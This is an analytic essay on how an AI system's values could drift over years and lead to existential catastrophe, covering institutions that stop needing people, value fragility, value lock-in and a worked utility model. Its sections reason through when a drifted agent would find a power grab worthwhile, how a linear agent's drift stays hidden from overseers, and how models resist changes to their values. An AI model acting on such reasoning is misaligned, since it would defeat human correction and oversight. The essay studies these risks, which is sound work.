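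Measurements can also change what people want, through intrinsification. An official who works for years to reduce the number of reported burglaries may come to care about the number itself. One test is to tell her that the figures were false. If she is horrified, she still cares about burglary, but if she mainly worries that someone might find out, her values have probably drifted.

### Institutions that need people

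Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower change that affects the whole of society. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think the economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned now. People maintain this alignment partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. But the systems also serve people because they can't work without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this dependence because it has always existed.

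People earn money by working and spend it on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of total output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A café's customers can afford coffee because somebody else needs their work. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

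Ideas and customs have needed people too. Some spread because they help those who adopt them, others because they exploit human weaknesses. But even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This limit would no longer hold if AI systems could invent ideas and pass them on to each other.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. People shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm. People did much of the spreading because they found the character entertaining, but the pattern also survived because language models could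 easily reproduce it.

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. A government that mistreats the families of its soldiers risks a coup, and individual police officers can refuse an order to shoot. Governments also have a reason to educate people whose work they will later tax. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI systems could provide the revenue, the officials and the soldiers.

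The epidemic planner's vaccines show how such a tie can break. An ordinary vaccination campaign needs thousands of nurses and willing patients, so it fails if the public strongly objects, even if no law requires the government to consult anyone. Robots could replace the nurses, and the contagious vaccine of the fifteenth year spreads without anyone's agreement. By then the planner's ministers no longer need anybody's cooperation, though they may be no crueller than before.

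This example also suggests that institutions' values may not really change in this account. If a state educated its citizens only because it needed skilled workers, it never valued their education for its own sake. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, it would treat people differently because its circumstances, not its final goals, had changed.

However, a state is made up of people, and most teachers and many ministers care about children. Their concern could last for a while after the state had lost its economic reason to educate children. But states that spent less on education could spend more on competing with their rivals, and officials who opposed education spending could rise faster. Selection and habit might then change the values of the people in charge. So the loss of human influence could begin without any change in values and cause one later. An AI system that followed such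 a state's instructions would serve people worse whether or not those values had changed.

### A feedback loop

One might expect these systems to correct each other. If the economy stopped providing people with an income, for example, the state could step in. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could backfire. Their example of redistribution, together with what they say about lobbying, gives the following loop:

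1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI systems. Wages fall, and so do the taxes that people pay on them.
2. The government taxes the profits of the AI companies and pays everybody an income, so people can still afford what they need.
3. The government now gets its revenue from the companies, while citizens get theirs from the government. They have lost influence over the state, and the state has gained influence over them.
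4. Politicians have less to lose by ignoring citizens and more to lose by upsetting the companies, which lobby for rules that favour automation.
5. Companies replace more workers, and the citizens who might object are in a weaker position than before.

Suppose taxes on wages provide 60 per cent of a government's revenue, and a third of all workers, earning average wages, go on strike. The government loses 20 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If taxes on wages provide only 6 per cent, the same strike costs it 2 per cent, which it could probably ignore.

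People can lose power through this loop even if nobody wants them to. The companies want to cut costs, and the government wants to prevent poverty. Paying everybody an income might well be the right policy, because the alternative could be worse, but it would make people's welfare depend more on the state continuing to care about them.

The fourth step seems the least certain. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still thoroughly democratic, perhaps because its democracy was well established before it found the oil. That suggests good institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to listen to its citizens. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so its example doesn't show what happens when nearly all the reasons disappear.

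Many people would also dispute the starting point, that governments and markets serve them even fairly well today. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that something now keeps these systems partly in line with what people want, not that the systems are just or satisfy everyone. If that something is already weak, people have less to lose, but they would also find it harder to organise resistance.

### Owners and voters

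Perhaps the most natural objection is that people would still own the AI systems. A shareholder keeps her shares when a company replaces its staff, and she can vote to replace its directors. If the AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how humans as a whole would lose control, although people without shares might.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich, or even become much richer, by owning capital. They think people could still lose influence, because owners would have to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise. An owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to one who didn't. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position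 when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

That example supports only part of the argument. The aristocrats lost power to the entrepreneurs who owned the new factories, so the example shows that owning the wrong assets is risky. Someone who owned shares in the leading AI companies would be more like the entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs understood and ran their factories, while most future shareholders would do neither. Shares also have value only while a state enforces their owners' rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop doing so.

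Voters, too, would keep their legal rights. They could elect a government that promised to limit the use of AI, and no company could lawfully stop it from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections might continue but gradually give voters less influence. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and eventually what the existing law was. If the laws became too complicated for people to follow, voters couldn't easily tell whether a government had kept its promises. Protest would be less effective against a state that could predict it and had automated its police.

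Voters might also use AI. If everyone had an AI adviser that was on their side, it could read new laws and explain which ones would harm them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Their main doubt is whether each system's loyalty to its own user would be enough. Every company's adviser might correctly tell it to automate, and every country's might correctly warn it not to fall behind, even though all the companies and countries would prefer that nobody automated. The disagreement depends largely on whether people who could see the problem could also agree on a solution and enforce it.

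Kulveit and colleagues think people can still do this, but see limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time. Requiring humans to make important decisions would cost money, and the more it cost, the harder companies would try to get around it. A country that adopted strict limits on its own might lose influence to countries that didn't. Citizens would have the best chance of getting such limits while their governments still needed their work, much as Gandhi has to set a limit on the pills while he still minds murder.

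## How changed values turn a plan into a catastrophe

An agent can acquire terrible values and never harm anyone. A night watchman might come to believe that his city would be better off burned down, but keep doing his rounds because he has no way to burn it. Changed values can cause an existential catastrophe only if the agent also has enough power to affect everybody and a plan that its old values would have ruled out, and if the results can't be undone.

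The epidemic planner has all of this in its fifteenth year. If it had tried a non-contagious version of its vaccine in one city, the same values might have led only to a scandal, an inquiry and a search for a cure.

### How much a small difference matters

*Value fragility* is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when powerful agents pursue them. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want to feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it really had. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't certain this case is possible. He thinks losing any one of these values could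 make the future worthless, but he doesn't say this about every human value.

He has no objection to a future full of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand. But he thinks their basic standards must come from ours, including the standards they use to revise their values. If they don't, he expects the loss to be permanent, because "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

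His examples remove a value completely. Carlsmith, citing the researcher Katja Grace, notes that these are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. A mind that cannot feel boredom is quite different from one that minds repetition 2 per cent less than it used to.

The more general argument comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Suppose an agent's slightly wrong values rank everyday options almost as the right values would. A very powerful agent can choose from vastly more options, including extremely unusual ones, and the two rankings of those options may be unrelated. The option ranked highest by the wrong values might then be no better, by the right values, than one picked at random. Carlsmith calls this the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen, but says it still needs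 an account of when and why the two rankings diverge.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of AI, gives an example. Some philosophers think a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences, and others think it goes well if people get what they want. Both groups favour curing diseases, because illness is unpleasant and stops people from doing what they want. But a civilisation that could redesign minds might fill them with unchanging bliss and leave them wanting almost nothing. The first group might consider this ideal, while the second would see very little value in it.

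Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they divide the resources of space. If ten factors each score 0.9 out of 1, the product is about 0.35. If nine score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 0.9, but the product is 0.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and very little suffering. They think even this world might lose most of its possible value, for example if it treated vast numbers of digital minds as property, though they admit that this view isn't intuitively obvious. By their definition, this world is less than half as good as the best feasible one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than having this one for certain. Many people would surely refuse the coin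 toss. By the standards of those people, an agent's values could drift quite far before the loss became catastrophic.

### Where value is not fragile

Carlsmith leaves open how often value is fragile, but he has described several cases in which it isn't:

- **Values that are easy to satisfy.** An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be content in a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible. The reverse is not true.
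- **Values that are mainly about avoiding something.** Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering has little to fear from a universe full of paperclips.
- **Values that include other people's.** An agent that cares to some extent about what others want may leave them fairly well off while it pursues its own aims.

He also thinks it matters how hard an agent pursues its values. An AI system with slightly odd ideas about being helpful and honest might behave much like one with the right ideas, as long as it doesn't search for the most extreme way of being helpful.

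Carlsmith is less convinced that dividing power among several agents would help. If one fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, people who care about none of these gain nothing from the division. Division may help more when values are corrupted gradually, because some of the other agents might have kept the original values and would have a reason to repair the damage.

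Carlsmith gives the example of a person whose values shift slightly when they read a book or fall in love. If value fragility were so extreme that every slight difference was fatal, nobody could trust even their own future self with great power. Hardly anyone believes this, which is some reason to think that many small changes are harmless.

The gradual argument requires value to be moderately fragile. If errors in an agent's values hardly mattered, drift would do no harm. If the slightest error were fatal, a system with merely acceptable values would be dangerous as soon as it became powerful, even without drift. The argument works best if the range of safe values is wide enough for developers to hit but narrow enough for an agent to drift out of. This range presumably shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful and can choose more extreme options, so an agent might leave it partly because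 its values moved and partly because the range shrank.

### From an imperfect goal to extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a hypothesis they call *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. In its weak version, it holds that virtually any goal an AI system might have would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, but set out an argument for it:

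1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. Unless something prevents it, an agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would probably also object to milder disruption, which could give the agent a reason to kill them sooner.
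4. Restrictions on the agent's actions will fail if it is powerful enough. It could work through people or institutions, build tools or copies of itself that the restrictions don't cover, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody had foreseen.

This version is weak because it only covers the limit of extreme optimisation. It doesn't predict how much optimisation would be fatal, and Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent that can optimise without limit. The second step is perhaps the most doubtful for agents with several values. An agent that also wanted to leave other people's property alone would have a reason not to take it apart, and it might do much less damage even without a perfect definition of property.

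According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Hibbard and others have objected that maximizing paperclips is hardly a sign of superintelligence. The paper nevertheless accepts that badly specified goals are a real problem, since people and AI agents both tend to pursue a stand-in for a value once it has become their main objective. The objection is partly about what to call intelligent, and a system that planned extremely well could be just as dangerous even if everyone agreed that its goal was stupid.

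If the hypothesis were true of almost every goal, it would presumably be true of the agent's original goal too, and drift would not explain the catastrophe. Drift matters more if the original values included something that kept the agent from pursuing any goal to the extreme. The epidemic planner always wanted fewer infections, but at first it also wanted people's agreement. It became dangerous as it cared less about agreement, even though its desire for fewer infections may not have changed.

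Nobody should test the hypothesis by building such an agent, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need to be informative. It couldn't just give the agent two actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining such concepts is part of the argument. It would also have to let the agent dismantle nearly everything, include an outcome that represents extinction, and give the agent some way around its restrictions. For a rigorous answer, experts would also have to be able to work out the agent's best strategy. A model that met all these conditions might be too complicated to solve, so current scientific methods could fail to detect even a real danger.

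### A slow change with a sudden effect

A model that simply labels some resources "human welfare" can show how quickly outcomes might change when values change slowly, but not whether drift would lead to extinction.

Suppose an agent controls a fixed stock of resources. It gives a share *x* to human welfare and the rest, 1 − *x*, to something else, such as improving its own forecasts. It weights welfare by *w* and the other use by 1 − *w*. The weight *w* starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.01 at each step.

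If the agent's utility is linear in resources, so that the last unit spent on welfare is worth as much as the first, then

U = wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

While *w* is above 0.5, 2*w* − 1 is positive, so more welfare increases utility and the agent puts all its resources into welfare. At step 40, *w* is exactly 0.5 and the agent doesn't care how it divides them. At step 41, *w* is 0.49 and the agent stops spending any resources on welfare.

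If its utility is logarithmic instead, every doubling of the resources for welfare is worth the same amount to it:

U = w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

At the best division, moving a little more to either side gains nothing. This happens when *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *w*. Welfare's share therefore always equals its weight, and at step 41 it is still 49 per cent.

Other agents fall between these two. If the utility from each use is proportional to the resources devoted to it raised to the power 0.9, utility is nearly linear in resources, and the best division satisfies *x*/(1 − *x*) = (*w*/(1 − *w*))¹⁰.

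| Step | Weight on welfare | Welfare's share, linear | Welfare's share, nearly linear | Welfare's share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.60 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 39 | 0.51 | 100% | 60% | 51% |
| 41 | 0.49 | 0% | 40% | 49% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0% | 2% | 40% |

A gradual change in an agent's values can cause a sudden change in outcomes. When the agent can divide its resources freely, whether this happens depends on the form of its utility function.

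The linear agent's drift is also harder to detect. For 39 steps, its overseers see it devote everything to human welfare, although the weight it gives welfare has fallen from 0.90 to 0.51. The logarithmic agent's overseers would see welfare's share fall by a percentage point at every step. The linear agent's overseers could detect the drift by asking about trades it has never had to make, but only if it answers honestly. At first, it would give up a unit of welfare only for more than 9 units of the other good, since 0.90/0.10 = 9. By step 20, it would accept anything above about 2.3 units.

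When the agent switches also depends on what the resources can produce. Suppose a new invention lets the agent produce three times as much of the other good from the same resources. The linear agent now abandons welfare once *w* falls below 0.75, at step 16 instead of step 41. If the invention arrives at step 30, the agent switches at once, and its overseers might blame the invention even though 30 steps of drift were most of the cause. The logarithmic agent doesn't change how it divides the resources, because tripling the output adds the same amount, (1 − *w*) ln 3, to its utility whatever the division.

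But logarithmic utility doesn't guarantee that people's lives get worse gradually. If people need at least a tenth of the resources to survive, they have just enough at step 80 and too little at step 81. If the agent controls a galaxy, however, even 1 per cent of its resources might make everybody rich. The logarithmic agent's remaining concern for people still benefits them, whereas the linear agent's has no effect after step 40. Similarly, Carlsmith describes a person who would like to be nice to every ant but has too many other priorities for this to affect what they do.

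Many decisions are also all-or-nothing. The epidemic planner either releases the contagious vaccine or doesn't, so a small change in its values can tip the decision whatever its utility function. The same is true of an attempt to seize power. Suppose an agent values a future in which it has taken control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and a future run by people at *B*. If an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the agent gains by trying only when *B* is below 30. Drift might lower *B* from 80 to 31 without any visible effect, and a further fall to 29 would make the attempt worthwhile to the agent.

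Carlsmith's analysis suggests why *B* might fall. Because value fragility works in both directions, an agent whose values have moved away from people's may see as little worth in a future run by people as they would see in one run by it. He also considers inhibitions that count against an attempt, such as a reluctance to lie or kill. Drift that weakened them could change the agent's decision even if *B* stayed the same. Most real attempts would presumably fail, and people might then retrain the agent or switch it off.

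### Value lock-in

*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it any more. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that "nobody can" is a little too strong, since those in power might be able to change their values but never want to. It prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say global value lock-in happens at a certain time if powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards all have values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

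Lock-in would have two effects. It would put an end to drift, and it would preserve whatever the values had become by then.

In the past, nobody could preserve their values for long. Rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and their institutions gradually took on other purposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, could remove these limits. Forethought illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution forever:

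1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of law enforcement and the army, whose machines also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in charge learn and change, it reloads the original one to check that they still have their original goals.

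The fourth step would be like letting a supreme court consult the people who wrote its constitution. It would also be a strong defence against gradual corruption, because it would compare each version with the first, not just with the previous one.

Digital storage makes the third step very reliable. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of changing by accident between checks. With three independent copies, the majority is wrong about a given bit only if it has changed in at least two of them, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. Each check can correct a copy that differs from the other two, so errors don't build up as they do when people copy a manuscript by hand.

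Using stored copies of a system to judge later versions protects the values the system had when it was copied. If the epidemic planner's makers had stored a copy in its first year, that copy would have objected to the final plan. If they had stored the first copy in the fourteenth year, it would have protected the corrupted values, and would even have treated a return to the planner's original respect for consent as an error to correct.

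Forethought also considers routes to lock-in that don't require a single machine: rulers who live forever or copy themselves, and people who alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. It suggests that a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because the regime could design its citizens to approve of it. The epidemic planner's vaccine has a similar effect, since people without curiosity or ambition are unlikely to rebel.

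### Doubts about permanence

Forethought expects history to settle down eventually, even though human values have always changed so far. It compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that history could settle down. Forethought's main reason for expecting it is that technology could remove the causes of past change, such as death, rebellion and surprising inventions.

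Hanson is more sceptical, arguing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lasting lock-in requires one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. The only scenario he thinks could even remotely produce this is "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he has long doubted such scenarios. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever.

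The point about aliens barely makes lock-in less serious, since the Earth will probably stop being habitable before then. The point about a single power is stronger. Forethought replies that countries could lock in values separately, or sign treaties that AGIs would enforce. But those countries would have to keep their rivals out, and each side of a treaty would have to verify that the other's military machines were loyal to the treaty.

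Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether preserving a system's data would preserve its values. A copy from year one would have no information about later inventions, and it might have no settled view on whether a contagious vaccine needs everyone's consent. Teaching it about the new world could change how it interpreted its own goals, but without that teaching it might give bad advice about new developments. Its makers could train many copies separately and check whether the copies agreed, though all of them might make the same mistake.

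Even some people who take lock-in seriously think the case is incomplete. The blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's series of essays on AI, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". But an AI system need not preserve its values for billions of years to cause an existential catastrophe. If it kills everyone, or permanently removes people's ability to recover, even a complete change in its values the next day would not help anybody.

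### How far values have moved by then

Growiec and Prettner expect an AI system's values to be locked in by default, since the system will resist any change that goes against them. But they also warn that a system which starts out well aligned may go through many transformations, or build successors, and end up with values that no longer serve people. Both could happen to the same system, because an agent can resist only the changes it foresees. Its values might drift while it is still learning how its own mind works, then stop changing once it understands enough to protect them.

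There is slight evidence that resistance to changes in values increases with capability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how language models valued futures in which their ranking of two outcomes would be reversed. Larger models were less inclined to accept such reversals. The experiment measured preferences and did not show that any model would act to prevent a change.

In the resource example, a linear agent that gained secure power and froze its values at step 30 would give all its resources to welfare, but one that did so at step 50 would give welfare nothing, and nobody could correct it. If the agent gained secure power at step 30 but its values kept drifting, it would switch away from welfare at step 41, when people could no longer stop it. If people could still overrule it then, they would see the switch at once and might lose only one step's resources.

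Early lock-in looks best in this example only because the agent's first values were good and could only get worse. If the linear agent froze its values at step 0, it would abandon welfare only if the other use of its resources became more than nine times as productive, whereas if it froze them at step 39, an improvement of just over 4 per cent would be enough, even though it would have behaved exactly the same way until then.

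## How this differs from the standard models of existential risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI build up and make each other worse, weakening society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission makes much difference.

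She sets her main example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Criminals can break into household devices, governments watch almost everyone, and fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, people riot, and distrust hinders every attempt to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

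Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble now spreads quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to criticise a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They assume that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity unless one of four things happens: technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough, people ban it, the systems have harmless goals, or safety measures work perfectly. Vredenburgh objects that any one of these may be enough against decisive risks but not against accumulative ones. Even if nobody could build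 a superintelligence, weaker systems throughout politics, business and the military could make society fragile.

She compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and for a long time nothing went wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Without failures that might have led to stricter rules, reserves kept falling until the whole system was vulnerable. A financial crisis can happen without anyone intending it, unlike nuclear war, her example of a decisive risk, which somebody with control of the weapons could start on purpose.

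Gradual corruption poses a different problem for the same model. Harmless goals would save humanity only for as long as AI systems kept them.

### What fails, and how fast

The epidemic planner's story fits neither hypothesis well. On the day the planner releases its contagious vaccine, the power grid works, the courts are open, the hospitals are better than ever, and society could probably survive a large cyberattack. But the planner's respect for consent has worn away. In the 2040 scenario, by contrast, nobody's aims need to change. The attackers may have wanted to do damage from the start, and the trading systems may pursue profit throughout.

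The planner's case fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis poorly, even if each change in its values counts as a small disruption. The disruptions she describes do damage when they happen, but most of the planner's changes made it faster and saved lives. Her hypothesis also involves many AI systems whose effects reinforce each other, whereas a single agent can drift by itself. She accepts that there may be pathways besides her two.

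Any scenario is clearer if we ask separately what fails and how fast it fails. Neither determines how quickly the harm follows, since a slow change in values can have a sudden effect.

| Scenario | What fails | How fast it fails | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculator | The agent's aims | They are wrong from the start | Suddenly |
| A bad round of retraining spoils a sound system | The agent's aims | Within days | Suddenly or slowly |
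| The epidemic planner releases its vaccine | The agent's aims | Over fifteen years | Suddenly |
| Competition favours agents that care only about growth | The values of a population | Over many generations | Slowly |
| Cyberattacks bring down a fragile world in 2040 | Society's resilience | Over more than a decade | Suddenly |
| Institutions stop needing people | People's influence | Over years or decades | Slowly |

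These failures can also occur together. A society with independent laboratories and a free press might discover what the vaccine does before the planner can release it. If years of smaller harms had closed the laboratories and destroyed trust in the press, the same drift in the planner's values would be much more dangerous. Drift can also make a society more fragile, because an agent that cares less about people may cause more of these smaller harms.

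### A catastrophe without a moment of failure

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. However, Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as reserving the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not for several events that are bad only in total. Ord adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment when humanity failed.

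The epidemic case has such a moment, but a variant of it might not. Suppose the planner never releases the vaccine. Instead, each new version of the planner gives slightly more cautious advice to schools, parents and employers, and after two centuries nobody wants anything except to stay healthy. This world has lost nearly everything, but it has had no existential catastrophe, as Ord uses the term, unless some point along the way was decisive.

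Ord could say that the decisive point was the last moment at which people could still have recovered, even if nobody noticed it. Sometimes there is such a moment, for instance when a system becomes strong enough to stop anyone from changing it. But the chance of recovery might fall smoothly, by a few percentage points per decade, and then no single decade is decisive. In a passage that Kasirzadeh cites, Ord himself contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change, which he describes as gradual and continuous. So he may mean only that the final loss happens at a particular time, even if its causes build up slowly.

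Bostrom judges an existential catastrophe by how much humanity loses and whether it can recover the loss. A technologically mature civilisation counts as a catastrophe if it is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and that nobody can feasibly put it right later. Neither condition depends on speed, and he explicitly includes civilisations that begin in an excellent state but are bound to degenerate. He also counts a civilisation that permanently stops developing, so a world of healthy people who want nothing more would qualify as either flawed or stagnant.

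Bostrom's definition requires someone to judge how good a future is, but if the judges' values have changed too, they might think a terrible future is wonderful. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which a reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants and everybody agrees on one. He thinks they could still choose a terrible future that merely looked best at the time. A future could therefore be a catastrophe even if everyone in it approves, so judging it requires some other standard, such as what people wanted before their values began to drift.

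*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, and whether it has to look catastrophic. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats it as a type of event and finds it surprisingly hard to say which type. Defining it as extinction alone would leave out permanent dictatorships, so she considers including any event that causes the loss of a large part of the future's value. By that definition, helping someone across the road is an existential catastrophe if it unpredictably leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds this a little strange, though perhaps acceptable. In the epidemic case, the consultation that delayed a vaccine by six weeks would qualify, because the planner's drift began with it.

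A definition of existential catastrophe could require the harm to be part of the event itself. Greaves points out that this would exclude even the standard examples, since most of what makes extinction so bad is the loss of a long future. She therefore turns to definitions based on expected value, under which an event is a catastrophe if it greatly reduces how good one should expect the future to be.

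This handles the road example, but it can miss gradual corruption. Suppose an agent's values change 100 times, and each change reduces the expected value of the future by 1 per cent of what is left. The future is then worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what it was, though no single change removed more than 1 per cent of its original value. The best solution is probably to count the whole series as one event, as historians do with the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom's wording allows this, but Ord's seems to rule it out.

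The choice of definition does not change how bad such a world would be, but it may affect whether anyone tries to prevent it. An agency responsible for preventing decisive events would have little reason to examine a change that causes a 1 per cent loss.

Vredenburgh describes a similar problem with the *precautionary principle*, very roughly the rule that one should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she points out that the principle leaves open whether it applies to one decision or to a whole series. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company wants to make 1,000 updates to an AI system, each with an independent chance of 0.01 per cent. Each update is well within the limit, but together they have a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, chance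 of causing a catastrophe.

The regulator could set a limit for the whole series instead, and the company would reach that limit after about 100 updates. But nobody can yet estimate the risk of one update this precisely, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians would take the longer view anyway, given how they have dealt with climate change.

### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith's report gives the most detailed version of the standard argument, and Kasirzadeh lists it among the conventional accounts of sudden catastrophe. But it also has something in common with gradual corruption, because Carlsmith says that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single system or release was responsible.

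At least when the agent is a machine, the gradual argument keeps Carlsmith's first two premises, that capable planning systems will be possible and that people will have strong incentives to build them. It also requires that people have an incentive to keep using and changing the system for years. One possible reason, which Carlsmith mentions, is that people may want systems that remember and learn as they work, even though systems with fixed weights are easier to control.

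The third premise, about how hard it is to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways, changes the most. In the gradual argument, the premise is that it is hard to *keep* a system sound through years of learning, updates and replacement. This could be true even if developers found a cheap and reliable way to build sound systems.

In Carlsmith's fourth premise, some systems seek power after deployment and do more than $1 trillion of damage. In the gradual argument, the trouble may start much later, and the agent may not need to seek power. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other faults usually do limited harm. He gives the example of a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. This does harm, but the system doesn't try to gain power or resist correction, so it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The epidemic planner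 could be dangerous even without seeking more power, because it already has a great deal.

According to the fifth premise, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The gradual argument also requires a permanent loss of some kind, but power-seeking need not be the cause. After the vaccine, people still have the legal right to overrule the planner but no longer want to. The sixth premise, that the loss is an existential catastrophe, is unchanged, but it may be true only by standards that the agent and the people no longer hold.

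Whether the system has to be misaligned when people deploy it depends on how misalignment is defined. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A system is *practically aligned* if it never behaves this way in response to any input it will actually receive. He counts only information that arrives through the channels the designers intended as input, so direct changes to the system's weights are excluded. Similarly, a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. If an aligned system accidentally builds a misaligned successor, Carlsmith still considers the first system aligned, though he says the accident may be a problem.

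This definition divides cases of drift into two groups. If the planner becomes callous because of what it reads and experiences at work, it was not practically aligned even on its first day, because it was already going to respond badly to later inputs. Its aims were good at the time, though, and examining them would have revealed nothing wrong, as with an honest customs officer who will give in after ten years of offers. But if the planner becomes callous through retraining, or through a mistake in designing its successor, the original planner may have been aligned in every sense Carlsmith defines. Gradual corruption can therefore lead to catastrophe even if the system was aligned at deployment.

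For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single point, but notes that it is often a longer process and that learning on the job makes the boundary less clear. If an agent keeps changing for fifteen years, each update is in effect another small deployment.

### Testing more than once

Kasirzadeh thinks her two kinds of risk need different oversight. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. Neither would necessarily detect a change in one agent's values, because detecting it requires a long record of that agent.

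| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual corruption of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fault enters | Usually before release | After release, as the effects of many systems combine | After release, as the agent learns or developers update or replace it |
| What a test before release can show | The fault itself, unless the system hides it | Whether one system is safe by itself | Whether the agent's aims are acceptable at that time |
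| Warning signs | Deception or attempts to gain power, though a capable system may avoid both | Growing fragility, which may cause no failures at first | A growing difference from the original agent, even while its work improves |
| What would help | Not releasing the system, and central control of development | Monitoring across society, stress tests and spare capacity | Repeated comparison with the original, the ability to restore it, and limits on its power |

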